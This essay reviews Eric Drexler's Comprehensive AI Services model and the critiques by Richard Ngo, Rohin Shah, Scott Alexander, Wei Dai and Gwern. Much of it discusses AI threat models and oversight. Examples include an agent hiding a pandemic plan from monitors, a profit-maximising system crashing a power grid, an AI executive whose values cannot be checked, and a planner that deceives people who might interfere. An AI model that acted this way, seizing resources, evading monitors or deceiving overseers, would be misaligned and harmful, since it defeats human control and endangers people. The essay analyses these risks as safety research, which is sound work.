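# Critiques of Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services by Richard Ngo, Scott Alexander and others

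## Drexler's case for many AI services instead of one agent

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model in which superhuman artificial intelligence could arrive as a growing collection of systems that each do limited tasks. Together, these systems could do any task, including building more such systems. Eric Drexler, an engineer who had made his name in nanotechnology, proposed the model in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as an alternative to the view that then dominated work on AI risk, in which one very capable machine pursues its own goals. Drexler was then working at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute alongside the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had done the most to spread that view.

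Readers of the report have since disagreed about whether a single integrated system that does most tasks itself would, once built, outcompete a collection of separate services, and whether powerful services would stay free of long-term goals. Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler for several months, raised both questions in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, published on the blog Thinking Complete on 12 January 2019. Another AI safety researcher, Rohin Shah, in a 2019 summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, accepted that services would come first but expected an integrated agent to beat them at most tasks once one existed. Wei Dai, commenting under Shah's summary, asked why nobody would wire services together into an agent. In August 2019, Scott Alexander brought the debate to a wider audience with *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex, where he summarized Drexler's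 question as "what if future AI looks a lot like current AI, but better?"

### The agent Drexler argued against

The older picture goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who observed in 1966 that a machine better than people at designing machines could design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and later Bostrom, worked out what might follow if this machine were an agent, meaning a system that plans and acts to bring about its goals. Drexler calls this an AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent, a single general system that improves itself and pursues long-term goals of open-ended scope.

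Theorists usually idealise such an agent as a utility maximiser. It has a function U that assigns a number to every possible outcome o. For each action a, it multiplies the value of each outcome by the probability that a leads to it, adds up the results as Σ P(o | a) · U(o), and takes the action with the largest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if by this rule. Their proof is a large part of why people expected very intelligent machines to follow it.

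The danger comes from what Bostrom calls instrumental subgoals. Whatever an agent's final goal is, it will usually help to stay in existence, keep the goal unchanged, become more intelligent, develop better technology and acquire resources. Drexler recalls an example from his doctoral supervisor, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine told to play the best possible game of chess could serve that goal by turning everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Greater intelligence would not prevent this because, according to Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

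Drexler thinks people came to picture advanced AI as a single agent because they had hardly any AI to look at when they first theorised about it, so they abstracted from human beings. In a talk with the same title as his report, Drexler (2018) said there was now better evidence in where AI systems came from (research and development) and what they did (tasks). He argued that much of the literature had carried over assumptions that fit animals better than software, including that an advanced AI exists continuously as an individual, learns from its own experience and develops by modifying itself.

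### How services become comprehensive

Drexler replaces the agent with services. Shah defines a service as an AI system that performs some task and delivers "bounded results" using limited time and resources. The client may be a person or another program.

Drexler's standard example is machine translation. The system takes in text, produces a translation, and stops. It can still know a great deal. A system translates chemistry textbooks better if it understands chemistry, and novels better if it understands people, so a really good translator might have superhuman knowledge of the world. Yet in his talk Drexler describes it as a mathematical function from one string of characters to another, and he does not think such a function is an agent.

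Other services are agents, which Drexler accepts as long as their goals are not open-ended. A self-driving car, for example, plans, decides and acts, but its task ends when it reaches its destination.

Drexler argues that a collection of such systems can be generally intelligent even if it lacks services for some tasks, because building a new service is itself a task. To make a translation system, for example, researchers pick the problem, gather texts, define a range of possible designs, choose a measure of success and run an optimisation procedure until it produces a good system. Each step has an end, and none requires competence at everything. If AI is going to automate all human tasks piece by piece, it will automate these too.

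Drexler could already point to some early cases of AI helping to develop AI. By 2017 researchers were using reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training that strengthens whatever behaviour scores well) to search for neural-network designs and better training algorithms. In the 2018 talk he says a senior person at DeepMind assured him that choosing a network's training settings would always need human judgment. He replied, "Do you take AI seriously or not?", and DeepMind then published a method that did it better than people. Drexler acknowledges that these successes were modest. Humans still had to define what the software searched through, and he expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time.

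Suppose a client wants something new, such as live subtitles for a language that no product covers. One service interprets the request and asks the client questions. Others propose designs, train a new system or combine existing speech and translation systems, test the result, and monitor how it performs in use. With enough services for building services, the collection can meet any demand, though no single system in it can. Drexler calls this "comprehensive", and says the word has the same role in CAIS that "general" has in AGI.

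Drexler argues that the same arrangement allows recursive improvement without any system rewriting itself. A better training algorithm joins a shared set of tools, which development services use to build both the next translator and the next search for training algorithms, so progress speeds up further progress. The translator in use stays fixed while developers collect experience from every copy, train an improved version centrally, test it and release it. Drexler calculates that if N self-driving cars pool their experience, gathering a given amount takes 1/N of the time and each car's share of the training cost also falls to 1/N, so a car that learned only from its own driving could not keep up.

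Drexler calls automated research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, although readers sometimes mistake his case for a forecast of slow or tame progress. He argues that basic research could run very fast with little human guidance, because an algorithm has no effect on the world until somebody applies it. Applications would need closer guidance, which he regards as part of making a product that anyone wants.

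Drexler had earlier made a similar argument about nanotechnology. Early discussion centred on self-replicating machines and the fear that runaway replicators would reduce the world to "grey goo". Drexler (2004) answered in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that systems that do not replicate themselves, the desktop "nanofactories" of his later work, would be a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things.

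### Why bounded tasks give no reason to seek power

Drexler builds on two qualifications in Bostrom's claim about instrumental subgoals. The claim covers a wide range of final goals but not all of them, and Bostrom's discussion assumes that the agent's goals concern the future. Google's translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating, and seizing computing power next week cannot improve a translation due in the next second. The orthogonality thesis then supports Drexler's case, because if any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, a system with superhuman intelligence can have a goal this limited.

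Drexler argues that optimisation pressure, which writers on AI risk tend to treat as the source of the danger, acts as a constraint when the task is bounded. Well-optimised components, he writes, "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". If developers score a translation system on the quality of its output minus a penalty for the computation it uses, any computation spent on modelling its owners or planning an escape lowers the score, and harder optimisation removes more of it. Optimising for one task also limits what a system can do at others, just as a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers.

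This seems right about translation, but how far it extends depends on what "bounded" means. Minsky's chess machine has a very narrow subject, yet its goal still leads it to grab resources, because "the best possible game" sets no limit on effort. A narrow subject therefore gives no protection by itself, and a developer has to limit time and resources and charge for their use. Shah adds that even then, an instrumental subgoal is still worth pursuing if it helps with the task before time runs out. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, who is broadly sympathetic to Drexler, sees many clear cases of narrow and broad goals and thinks the distinction could become fairly rigorous, but is dissatisfied with the available descriptions of it.

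Drexler argues that a collection of bounded AI services need not amount to a single agent. He says people in informal discussions of AI safety widely assumed that a system made of rational agents must behave as one, and he thinks the case for this is extraordinarily weak. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for rationality are easy to meet. An agent that never acts meets them, and so does an agent that acts exactly once, since it has no chance to be inconsistent. Calling a translator rational therefore tells us almost nothing about what it will do. The conditions also do not carry over from the parts to the whole. There is no canonical way to add up the utilities of different agents, and game theory has many examples of rational players reaching an outcome that they all like less than another available one.

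Some of the conflict between services is deliberate. One service proposes a plan and another is designed to find fault with it. A client can consult the critic without the proposer, which would make no sense if the two were a single agent.

This establishes that a system of services need not be a utility maximiser. It does not rule out that some such system will act like one, and Drexler does not claim that it does. He grants that a large enough collection of services would drift towards the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, because software that provides value survives while other software is scrapped, competition improves the technology, and useful systems attract resources. He calls these drifts tropisms, after the way a plant grows towards light, and compares them to trends in an economy, where nobody has to plan the overall result.

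### What an agent would add

Drexler answers two arguments that AGI agents are more or less unavoidable. The first is that self-improving AI might produce them whether or not anyone wanted them. Drexler thinks automated research removes this reason, because the improvement no longer has to happen inside an agent. The second is that agents might be so valuable that people would inevitably build them. Drexler replies that people value AI systems for what they can do, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. None of these tasks requires every competence at once, and a general demand for new competences is a demand for services that develop them.

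Drexler also argues that the agent only looks simple. Anyone who says that a machine "improves itself" is assuming that it contains the equivalent of a fully automated research programme. Anyone who says it has "general intelligence" is assuming the equivalent of a comprehensive range of services and the means of coordinating them. Calling all that machinery an agent does not remove any of it. Someone who assumes an unexplained breakthrough for the agent should also allow it for services. In an email that Shah published with permission, Drexler attributes the widespread intuition that agents would be more integrated, flexible or efficient to "an illusion of simplicity".

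A single agent would also be less safe. When services are separate, developers can test each one, control what information it receives, commission competing versions and use one system to check another. They would lose most of these options if they combined the same functions in a single self-modifying system.

I think part of this is true by definition.

Drexler intends "comprehensive" to cover exactly what "general" covers, so no agent could offer a service beyond the scope of CAIS. This definition leaves open how well and how efficiently a collection of services would perform tasks compared with one integrated system. Ngo and Shah disagree with Drexler on this engineering question.

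### Drexler's concessions

Drexler presents CAIS partly as a description of how AI was developing and partly as a recommendation to keep developing it that way. The recommendation would be pointless if the outcome were certain. His firmest prediction is that very capable services will come, or readily could come, before very capable AGI agents. He did not claim that agents are impossible or that services are safe, though critics often write as if he had.

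Drexler says there is "no bright line between safe CAI services and unsafe AGI agents". Services that can build anything can build an agent, so they would make AGI agents easier to create. Because many people want to build AGI, he thinks it likely that AGI "will, in fact, be realized unless actively prevented". Without proper direction or constraint, such agents could pose catastrophic or even existential risks. He hopes that by then people will have superhuman services to help them understand and contain what they are building. Wei Dai later questioned this hope.

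Drexler also warns that coupled services may develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors", and says the conditions for avoiding this need further study. He points out that evolution produced powerful agents out of much lesser cognitive systems. He expects bad interactions among services to be routine, and counts on researchers to gain experience with them while the stakes are still low.

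Drexler's most concrete warning is about a system driven by reinforcement learning to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. The system can read and write across the internet and call on other AI services. It could take a short position, a bet that some price will fall, and then raise the value of the bet by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. Drexler calls this example "unpleasantly realistic". Elsewhere in his report, he writes of the "possibility (or likelihood)" that people will build adaptive agents with open-ended goals of this kind, which he says pose particularly difficult problems.

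## Richard Ngo's objections and the replies to them

Ngo accepts much of Drexler's forecast. He expects AI services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a superhuman AGI, meaning a single system that does nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as any human. Deep learning might keep succeeding where training data is plentiful without producing systems that can reason in general ways. For example, a system could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as lawyers do. If the same happened across most professions, society could change enormously before AI became dangerous in the way safety researchers usually discuss.

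Ngo first worded this concession more vaguely, writing only that services "superhuman in many ways" would come before a general system. A reader objected that computers had already met that standard by beating people at arithmetic. Ngo then rewrote it as a claim about jobs, which he said would be false if doing human jobs well required abilities close to those of AGI.

Ngo objects to CAIS on the grounds that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He defends this by claiming that the first strongly superhuman system will probably be an open-ended agent, that a system of services would behave much like an agent anyway, and that researchers should concentrate on agents in either case. Shah answered him point by point in the comments under the post on the forum LessWrong. Drexler's report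 already contained replies to several of the arguments.

### Will the first superhuman system be an agent?

Ngo points out that humans, the only general intelligence anyone has seen, are individuals who pursue open-ended goals. He thinks this precedent matters most if AI progress comes from semi-random search with a lot of computing power, similar to evolution, rather than from principled design.

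Shah thought that how earlier technologies had developed was stronger evidence than evolution. Ngo replied that no earlier technology looked like a unified agent, but none looked like a distributed system that could do every human task either. Shah called this "reference class tennis", since each of them could keep citing the comparison that suited him, but he agreed that evolution deserved some weight. Another commenter made what is probably a better point, that the result of a search depends on what it selects for. Evolution selected for reproduction, which seems to favour agents. AI researchers select for programs that make money or impress other researchers, and if services do that, researchers will find services.

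Ngo also expected researchers to favour agents because people think in terms of individuals with goals. Shah found this argument weak, since AI researchers had spent years on expert systems and other programs that nobody would describe as individuals with goals. Ngo answered that reinforcement learning was an example of the bias. He said he would withdraw the objection if most researchers took AGI from supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) as seriously as AGI from reinforcement learning. Shah thought they had good reasons not to, mainly that supervised learning limits a system to human performance.

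Humans learned about the world by interacting with it fairly freely, and many researchers hoped to reach superhuman AGI in a similar way, by training agents in simulated worlds. Ngo says such agents would not be bounded in the way CAIS predicts, even if people used them as services.

Drexler addresses this case in his report and grants much of the premise. He finds it plausible that general learning ability requires human-like experience, and he notes that researchers already build agents that seek out novelty and plan inside learned models of the world. But he denies that human-like skills bring human-like goals. An agent can learn any number of bounded tasks through curiosity and imitation without acquiring anything like a life goal. He also suggests that if open-ended training produced an opaque and troublesome agent, developers could use its abilities to build a compact system that still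 learns generally but lacks the dangerous goals and knowledge. Extracting a skill from a trained system can be easier than learning it from experience.

This shows that open-ended training need not lead to open-ended goals, but Ngo's argument only requires that it does so often enough. Drexler's remedy also depends on developers bothering to extract the skills when they already have a working agent. Drexler acknowledges that human-like learning brings special risks, and cites the chatbot XiaoIce, which was trained to form supportive emotional relationships with people and to make conversations as long as possible, among other objectives.

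Drexler distinguishes learning from competence, stressing that a system can learn during training and then run with its abilities fixed. Shah finds the distinction useful, but thinks it does not address agents that keep learning or planning while in use. Two years later he explained how such an agent could avoid detection. It could plan to engineer a pandemic, read genetics textbooks until it was confident that the plan would work, and only then act, without any failed practice attempts at taking over the world.

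### Can people divide up the work?

Ngo's argument about task decomposition is harder for Drexler to answer. He says that many complex tasks do not split easily into separate subtasks, and gives writing the post itself as an example. For most of the writing, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. That impression came from conversations and essays, drew on a wide range of background knowledge, and kept changing as he wrote. Ngo could not see how several services would share the job of understanding an idea, or how one service that did all the understanding would work with another that wrote the essay.

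Ngo objects to the requirement that humans specify, or even understand, what each module of an AI does and how it connects to the others, though he does not object to modularity itself. Systems that learned their own internal representations were already beating systems with human-made ones, and he thinks this is because people are not smart enough to know what the best cognitive structures look like. Calling the learned modules services would not answer the objection, because CAIS needs each service to perform a specific, known task. Otherwise, Ngo says, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service, and the combination would still be unsafe in all the standard ways.

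Shah agrees with Ngo here. He thinks deep learning has shown that end-to-end training, in which one system learns the whole task from input to result, beats a structured approach wherever it is possible. This had happened in computer vision and language processing and seemed to be happening in robotics. He still expects services to come first because structured approaches tend to arrive sooner and need less computing power.

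Shah later argued more precisely that, for any task, end-to-end training outperforms structured systems once there is enough data, computing power and model capacity, and that harder tasks need more of all three. At any moment, structured systems would handle the most complex tasks that AI can do. As resources grew, end-to-end systems would take over those tasks, while people found harder ones for structured systems. Shah expected this to continue until AI was a little past human level.

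Drexler doubts that end-to-end training makes sense for a system with truly general abilities. He asks what inputs a system would take if it had to hold conversations, drive cars and do AI research, and what single objective would train it well at all three. Researchers had trouble transferring learning even between similar games, so he sees no compelling advantage in learning radically different tasks together. He would rather train components in depth and reuse them. For example, children often chase balls in playgrounds but rarely into the road, so a car that learned only from roads would model this behaviour poorly and could use a better model trained elsewhere.

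Reusable components also partly answer another of Ngo's arguments. Humans use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks, so Ngo expects that if many services need similar faculties, unifying those services will be more efficient. In Drexler's model, the services could instead share a component that provides the common faculty. This works well for a faculty such as modelling human behaviour. But Ngo also expects a unified system to pick up new tasks rapidly without retraining, and here the reply is weaker, because a component that could quickly learn any task would already be close to what he calls AGI.

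Drexler's argument also relies on the poor transfer of learning between tasks in 2017. Foundation models, which are large models trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, would later test this limit. Drexler accepts that if end-to-end training scaled efficiently to very broad abilities, developers might lose the separate components his safety measures depend on.

Some designs fall between separate services and a single system. A commenter on Shah's summary, jvmncs, imagined a language model that supplies a translator, several text classifiers and a keyboard's auto-correction, and improves using the errors each one sends back. Shah broadly agreed that such arrangements were possible, but thought the main problem was that the shared representation would become more specialised to the services using it and harder for people to interpret. A collection of services could therefore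 gradually lose much of its transparency even if nobody decided to build an agent.

Drexler emailed Shah that the apparent efficiency of agents was "an illusion of simplicity", and that flexible computation is useful for bounded tasks, however far ahead a system plans and however much it knows. Shah agreed that agents hide their mechanism in an opaque box. He disagreed with Drexler about whether future systems will be modular and transparent or opaque and integrated, because he expected integrated systems to gradually replace services on each task. He was unsure how much they disagreed about whether integrated systems will have long-term goals. He thought it reasonable to predict that these systems would specialise in bounded tasks and would not search broadly for long-term plans, but he would still worry about inner optimisers, which are trained systems that themselves search for ways to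 achieve some objective.

Shah's distinction weakens Ngo's first claim, that the first superhuman system will be both unified and open-ended. The arguments from decomposition, learned interfaces and shared faculties support "unified" but have very little bearing on the system's goals. Ngo's support for "open-ended" is mainly the human precedent and the expectation that developers will train agents in open-ended ways.

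### Would a system of services act like an agent?

Even if the first superintelligence is a system of services, Ngo expects people to be removed from it because it would be more efficient without them. Once a chief executive cannot improve on an AI's strategic advice or another AI's implementation of it, the company has no reason to keep one. The narrow systems would then consolidate into one that makes decisions and takes actions, and its owners might well give it an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threat models.

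Drexler replies that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. He expects AI to directly control missile defence and high-frequency trading, because they reward speed. Strategic decisions allow more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. A strategy chosen slowly can still include fast responses. For example, US nuclear strategy, which was planned over decades, provides for a swift counterstrike. In an emergency, a leader could scan a menu of good options and "make a quick, gut choice". Drexler expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out, because giving it up would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits.

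Shah weakly expected people to stay involved in nearly all important decisions, at least until AI had helped with problems like curing cancer and ending global poverty. He compared this to using Google Maps, where he basically always follows the directions but checks that they don't send him down a closed road. Companies with AI chief executives might outcompete the rest, but he doubted that a human check would slow a company much if AI advisers did most of the thinking.

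Ngo thought this kind of involvement was irrelevant. The AI would act on its own while a human stood ready to stop it, so the AI would have the role of today's chief executives and the humans that of today's boards. He regarded chief executives as about the most maximiser-like humans, because they pursue fairly clear measures of success, can take almost any kind of action, and must deal with surprises from anywhere in the world. If an AI did this job well, people might not be able to tell whether it cared about moral limits or was only constrained by public opinion for now. Shah agreed that an AI chief executive would be risky. But he thought society has significant control over chief executives, and he did not think an AI chief executive made of services would literally maximise a long-term goal.

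Drexler is persuasive that people will have time to choose, but choosing gives them control only if they can judge the options. Ngo's example starts when they no longer can. Drexler warns elsewhere in the report that competition may favour AI systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

The other route to agency that Ngo describes is an overseer service, which chooses and combines other services to carry out arbitrary tasks. Ngo thinks that combining bounded modules for a new task requires a broad understanding of the world. If developers train one service to do this and it turns out to be goal-oriented, it can use all the others for its own goals. An image classifier or a translator may be naturally short-sighted, but an overseer would probably need superhuman planning and arbitrarily long episodes (the stretches of activity over which training scores a system) to implement and monitor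 complex plans.

Long episodes also weaken the protection Shah relies on. He hoped that no service could seize a lot of resources and use them productively before its time ran out. That hope is reasonable for a translation service that runs for a second, but much less reassuring for a service that oversees a project for several years.

Shah replied that broad understanding is compatible with bounded goals, as translation shows, but agreed that services with long-term goals would be dangerous. People could still monitor which services the overseer called on. In Drexler's example, people would expect a system that organises food production to use services for preparing and delivering food. If it started using services for making neurotoxins that could go into food, that could trigger a warning.

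Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer itself out of bounded services, and Shah said he would make the same argument. Ngo then suggested that the need for long time horizons probably also depended on how far such tasks could be decomposed. Shah agreed that "decomposability is the crux". If people can split large-scale planning into bounded pieces without losing much performance, they can avoid an overseer with long-term goals. Otherwise, Ngo's dilemma still applies to the overseer, which has power over all the other services.

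### Should research still focus on agents?

Ngo is less confident in his third claim, that technical researchers should focus on superintelligent agents with unbounded goals even if services come first. He expects people to be able to build such agents eventually. Once somebody does, he thinks the agents will overtake systems of services because they will have a more efficient internal structure and will try harder to improve themselves. He does not want to rely on the whole world agreeing not to build them.

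Ngo's argument about priorities depends on the size of each risk. If one kind of AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe and another has a 5% chance, research that cuts the larger risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points (0.10 × 50). Research that cuts the smaller risk by nine-tenths removes only 4.5 (0.90 × 5), and even eliminating that risk would remove only 5. Ngo thinks agents are significantly more dangerous than services, so his argument implies that work on agents should take priority unless work on services is much more tractable.

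The calculation assumes that both kinds of AI exist. If services are certain to arrive and agents are not, the 5 points must be multiplied by the chance that anyone builds agents, and the comparison reverses if that chance is below 90%. The calculation is a hard test of Ngo's argument, though, because it assumes that research on services achieves nine times the proportional reduction that research on agents does. Ngo made the general point more simply in the comments, saying that if agents are ten times as dangerous as services, they are the bigger threat as long as the chance of building them exceeds 10%.

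Shah objected that agents could be "ten times as dangerous" as services only if services were fairly safe. If services had more than a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, ten times that chance would exceed 100%. He also pointed out that one person was working on CAIS while tens or hundreds were working on agents, so an extra researcher might achieve more on services even if agents mattered more overall.

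Shah's main answer was that priorities depend on whether agents or comprehensive services come first. If agents come first, he agreed that researchers should work on making them safe. If services come first, he thought it reasonable to work on services and then either prevent agents or control them from outside. Confining an agent or supervising it with a strong overseer is much more likely to work in a world that already has powerful services. Ngo doubted that the world would coordinate well enough, partly because a period of fairly harmless services would convince people that the warnings about existential risk had been wrong. Shah put the chance of getting both powerful services and good coordination at maybe 5%, and called the number completely made up.

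Shah is right that the order matters, but his answer does not resolve Ngo's concern about agents. Even if services come first, people will still have to deal with agents later, and Shah conceded that agents would probably improve themselves faster, though he did not expect a huge effect. The case for starting with services is therefore strongest if doing so gives people enough time to prepare for agents.

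Ngo expected the first half of CAIS to come true. Services would spread through every industry but never become good enough to be comprehensive, while research on agents would continue in parallel and eventually overtake them. Shah thought this was a good model, though not clearly better than Drexler's.

Ngo concludes that CAIS may describe the early steps towards AGI well but is a worse guide to the period that worries him most. He credits Drexler with making people specify which tasks they expect AGI to do, but fears that a fuzzy notion of "service" has replaced a fuzzy notion of AGI. He values CAIS most as a research agenda, and wants people to investigate whether AI made of modular, bounded parts would be safer or more dangerous than the alternatives. He originally also favoured looking for ways to make CAIS more likely, but withdrew this after Wei Dai objected that the risky services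 might arrive before the protective ones. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, part of his later debate with Yudkowsky, starts from the premise that AIs had solved several "grand challenges" with far less generality than people had expected them to need.

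## Scott Alexander's review and Wei Dai's objections

Alexander reviewed Drexler's report seven months after Ngo did, for readers who mostly knew the subject from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The argument for services seemed like common sense to him, and he wondered why he had missed it when he read Bostrom in 2014. But people he showed the review to told him they still expected agents, and he ended the review without much of an opinion.

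He explains the idea by comparing it with physical machines. The human body can run, lift and fight because evolution had to fit all these abilities into one animal. Engineers could separate them, so they built the car, the crane and the gun. In the same way, evolution combined writing, inventing and planning in one kind of intelligence that also has drives, and engineers need not copy it. In 2019, Google Translate and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo were different systems, and nobody had a reason to merge them.

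The comparison is a good reason not to treat evolution as a blueprint, but it is weaker if mental abilities are harder to separate than physical ones. For example, knowing some history helps a strategist plan, whereas adding the ability to drive would not make a crane better at lifting.

The review is misleading about self-improvement. Automated research is central to Drexler's model, but Alexander writes that services would not improve themselves, that human researchers would still have to put their results together, and that automating all of AI research would be an odd project that nobody would choose first. He is right that no service in the model rewrites itself. In Drexler's account, people can participate in the research, guide it by setting objectives and assessing results, or monitor it for danger. Only participation can slow the work down, and Drexler considers it optional in basic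 research.

The mistake matters because once services can do all of AI research, they could soon help somebody build an agent. This possibility is the basis of Wei Dai's main objection.

### Alexander's three questions

Alexander asks whether some tasks need general intelligence. His example is planning a defence against nuclear attack, where an AI would have few past cases to learn from. Human planners rely on common sense instead, which presumably comes from knowing something about thousands of subjects.

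Drexler answers with his standard example of translation, in which broad knowledge serves a narrow task. He describes a Google model that translated between twelve pairs of languages nearly as well as the best single-pair models, with no more parameters. The model encoded sentences with the same meaning similarly across languages, so it seemed to represent meaning largely independently of language. Drexler would not separate subjects from one another, since a chemistry module works better if it can draw on mathematics. The system stays safe because developers train it only to translate. They never had to define translation formally, because the examples, the scoring and the limits on computing power determined the task.

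This deals with the breadth of knowledge but not the shortage of examples. Google's translation systems learned from tens of millions of sentence pairs, and no comparable record of nuclear wars exists. Those pairs also defined the systems' task, so a developer with few examples has less to train a system on and less to keep its task narrow. Drexler says it is an open question how many tasks resemble translation. He also warns that the same broad understanding could create enormous risks in an autonomous corporation that maximises profit without constraint.

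Alexander then asks whether agents might be easier to train than services. Developers who want an all-round reasoner might let AIs train themselves in simulated worlds, as AlphaGo did by playing against itself, and agent-like drives could emerge along the way. Ngo had raised a similar possibility, and Drexler replied that developers could use a troublesome agent to build a safer system. Drexler's report explains why this might work even if nobody understands the agent. Developers would select for the most compact program that can still learn new tasks, which would remove knowledge of geography, history and anything else that a dangerous plan would need. Alexander worries that designers might not realise they had made an agent, or might see no problem with it, and so would have no reason to take these steps.

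Alexander also asks whether agency can be separated from thinking. Animals direct their senses towards whatever serves their goals, and people decide which books to read, whose advice to seek and which part of a problem to try first. AI systems had solved very hard problems without making such choices in an agent-like way, but Alexander did not know whether that could continue. Drexler's report answers this only indirectly, by arguing that training for a bounded task discourages computation that does not help with the task. This could also apply to choices about attention, so that a system might choose its next experiment only because the result would help it finish.

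### The pressure to build agents

Bostrom's best-known example of a dangerous agent is a machine that turns the world into paperclips because its goal is to make as many as possible. Alexander imagines a paperclip system built with the technology of 2019. It would study records of how people had obtained paperclips, learn which methods worked and suggest plans to a human, who would then make paperclips 10% more effectively. It could not devise a strategy far outside its data. Alexander finds this reassuring because it means that building Bostrom's agent would take a very different kind of project from existing AI. But the agent would also be much more effective, so he expects pressure to build it eventually. He says he does not understand why Drexler disagrees.

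Drexler compares the agent with the whole range of services. A manufacturer dissatisfied with a 10% gain could ask other services to invent a new process, design the factory and train any systems it needed. The manufacturer supplies the goal of making more paperclips, so no machine needs goals of its own. Alexander's 10% figure therefore understates what services could do. His argument still holds if one agent could do all this faster or more cheaply, a question on which Shah and Drexler disagreed.

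Several people who disagreed with the review referred Alexander to Gwern's earlier essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, was answering a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky wanted advanced AI to work like Google Maps, which calculates the best route and shows it to the driver, rather than like an agent, which would calculate the best action and then take it.

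Gwern argues first that agents are worth more because people want results rather than advice, and because human approval slows everything down. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, and AI makes the rest s times faster, the whole process becomes 1/(h + (1 − h)/s) times faster. However large s is, this cannot exceed 1/h. If a human overseer causes half of a trading program's delay, speeding up the rest can't make it more than twice as fast. People may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players let the computers do most of the play and chose among their suggestions. By about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

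Gwern also argues that agents think better. A system can get more from the same data and computing power if it chooses which parts of the input to concentrate on, which examples to learn from and what experiment to run next. He adds a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, assuming it has enough data to learn which situation it is in. The agent can match the tool by declining to act when acting would not help, and it can do better when acting would help.

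The economic argument weakens Karnofsky's position more than Drexler's, because Drexler's services include self-driving cars and can act without asking permission each time. The argument about intelligence applies to services, but it uses a very broad idea of action. One of Gwern's examples is the attention mechanism, which lets a translation system return to the important parts of a sentence. That system selects what to process but has no goal beyond the translation. Gwern makes a good case that capable systems will control their own computation, and a weaker one that they will have long-term goals. The two are more closely linked when the useful choices include running experiments and gathering data in the outside world.

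A reader commenting on Shah's summary raised Gwern's argument. Shah took its main point to be that agents, unlike tools, can improve their own cognition. He replied that in Drexler's model, separate services improve the cognition of other services, so the collection gets the same benefit without becoming a classical agent. But he expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services.

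Alexander returned to the subject in *Practically-a-book review* (2022), which covers a debate between Yudkowsky and Ngo. Yudkowsky argued against Ngo that the line between tools and agents blurs as AI becomes more sophisticated. By June 2026, Alexander seemed to think AI needed more agency. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he wrote that AI was in a sense already smart enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs, but that its remaining limitations included being "unagentic", confused and prone to hallucinating. He gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do those jobs by 2034.

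### Would anyone have time to prepare?

In his review, Alexander repeats Drexler's hope that people will have superintelligent services to protect them by the time somebody builds a dangerous agent. Wei Dai had already challenged this hope in January 2019, in the comments under Shah's summary.

Drexler proposes that people use services to build defences before any such agent exists. Some services would invent attacks and others would design ways to stop them, in simulations that give the defenders far greater resources. People would then deploy the best defences with a wide margin of safety, and monitor the physical capabilities of anyone they did not trust. Drexler points out that Bostrom's "superpowers" are relative, since an agent has one only if it far exceeds the rest of civilisation at something important. A superintelligent agent that arrived after these preparations might therefore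 have no superpowers.

The plan depends on a period of what Drexler calls "unopposed preparation", and Wei Dai could not see why there would be one, since somebody could combine powerful services into an agent, or use them to design one, as soon as they existed. Drexler had argued only that services can come before agents, which does not mean that they will come long before.

Shah first answered on Drexler's behalf that nobody would have much reason to hurry to build an agent, because it would not be much more capable than the existing services. Wei Dai replied that the world would then need no special defences against agents, yet Drexler spends a whole section on such defences. He guessed that Drexler was relying on another claim, that people widely believe agents will require conceptual breakthroughs. Shah then argued on his own account that existing methods produced systems that optimise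 over a limited period, and that it was quite unclear how to use those methods to build a system that pursues long-term goals. Wei Dai answered that it was also unclear how to build many of the services, so he saw no reason to expect this breakthrough to come last.

He then proposed a simple design. Drexler expects AI to give leaders strategic advice, so a service that makes long-term plans would already exist. Somebody could connect it to a service that carries out plans, and connect that service to the internet so that it could call on any others it needed. Wei Dai asked where the extra difficulty was supposed to come from.

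Shah thought Drexler would not call the result an AGI agent. Nobody would have trained the whole system towards a single goal, and its behavior would depend on what its user asked for. People could also read a plan before anything acted on it, and check it against a model of what humans approve of. This difference is real, but it protects people only if the user wants the protection. Wei Dai imagined a user in a hurry who removes the human-readable stage and has the planner write directly for machines. Shah agreed that the question was an important crux, and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough that everyone should accept his position.

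### Curing cancer

Wei Dai asked what would happen if somebody told the planning service to cure cancer, since a planner with a bounded job could still produce a plan that would cause human extinction and involve deceiving anyone likely to interfere. Shah conceded that he had been wrong to suggest otherwise. The dangerous subgoals would then belong to the plan rather than to the service that wrote it. He felt this made them easier to deal with, partly because people could inspect the plan and ask for a sensible reading of the request instead of a literal one, but he admitted he could not really say why.

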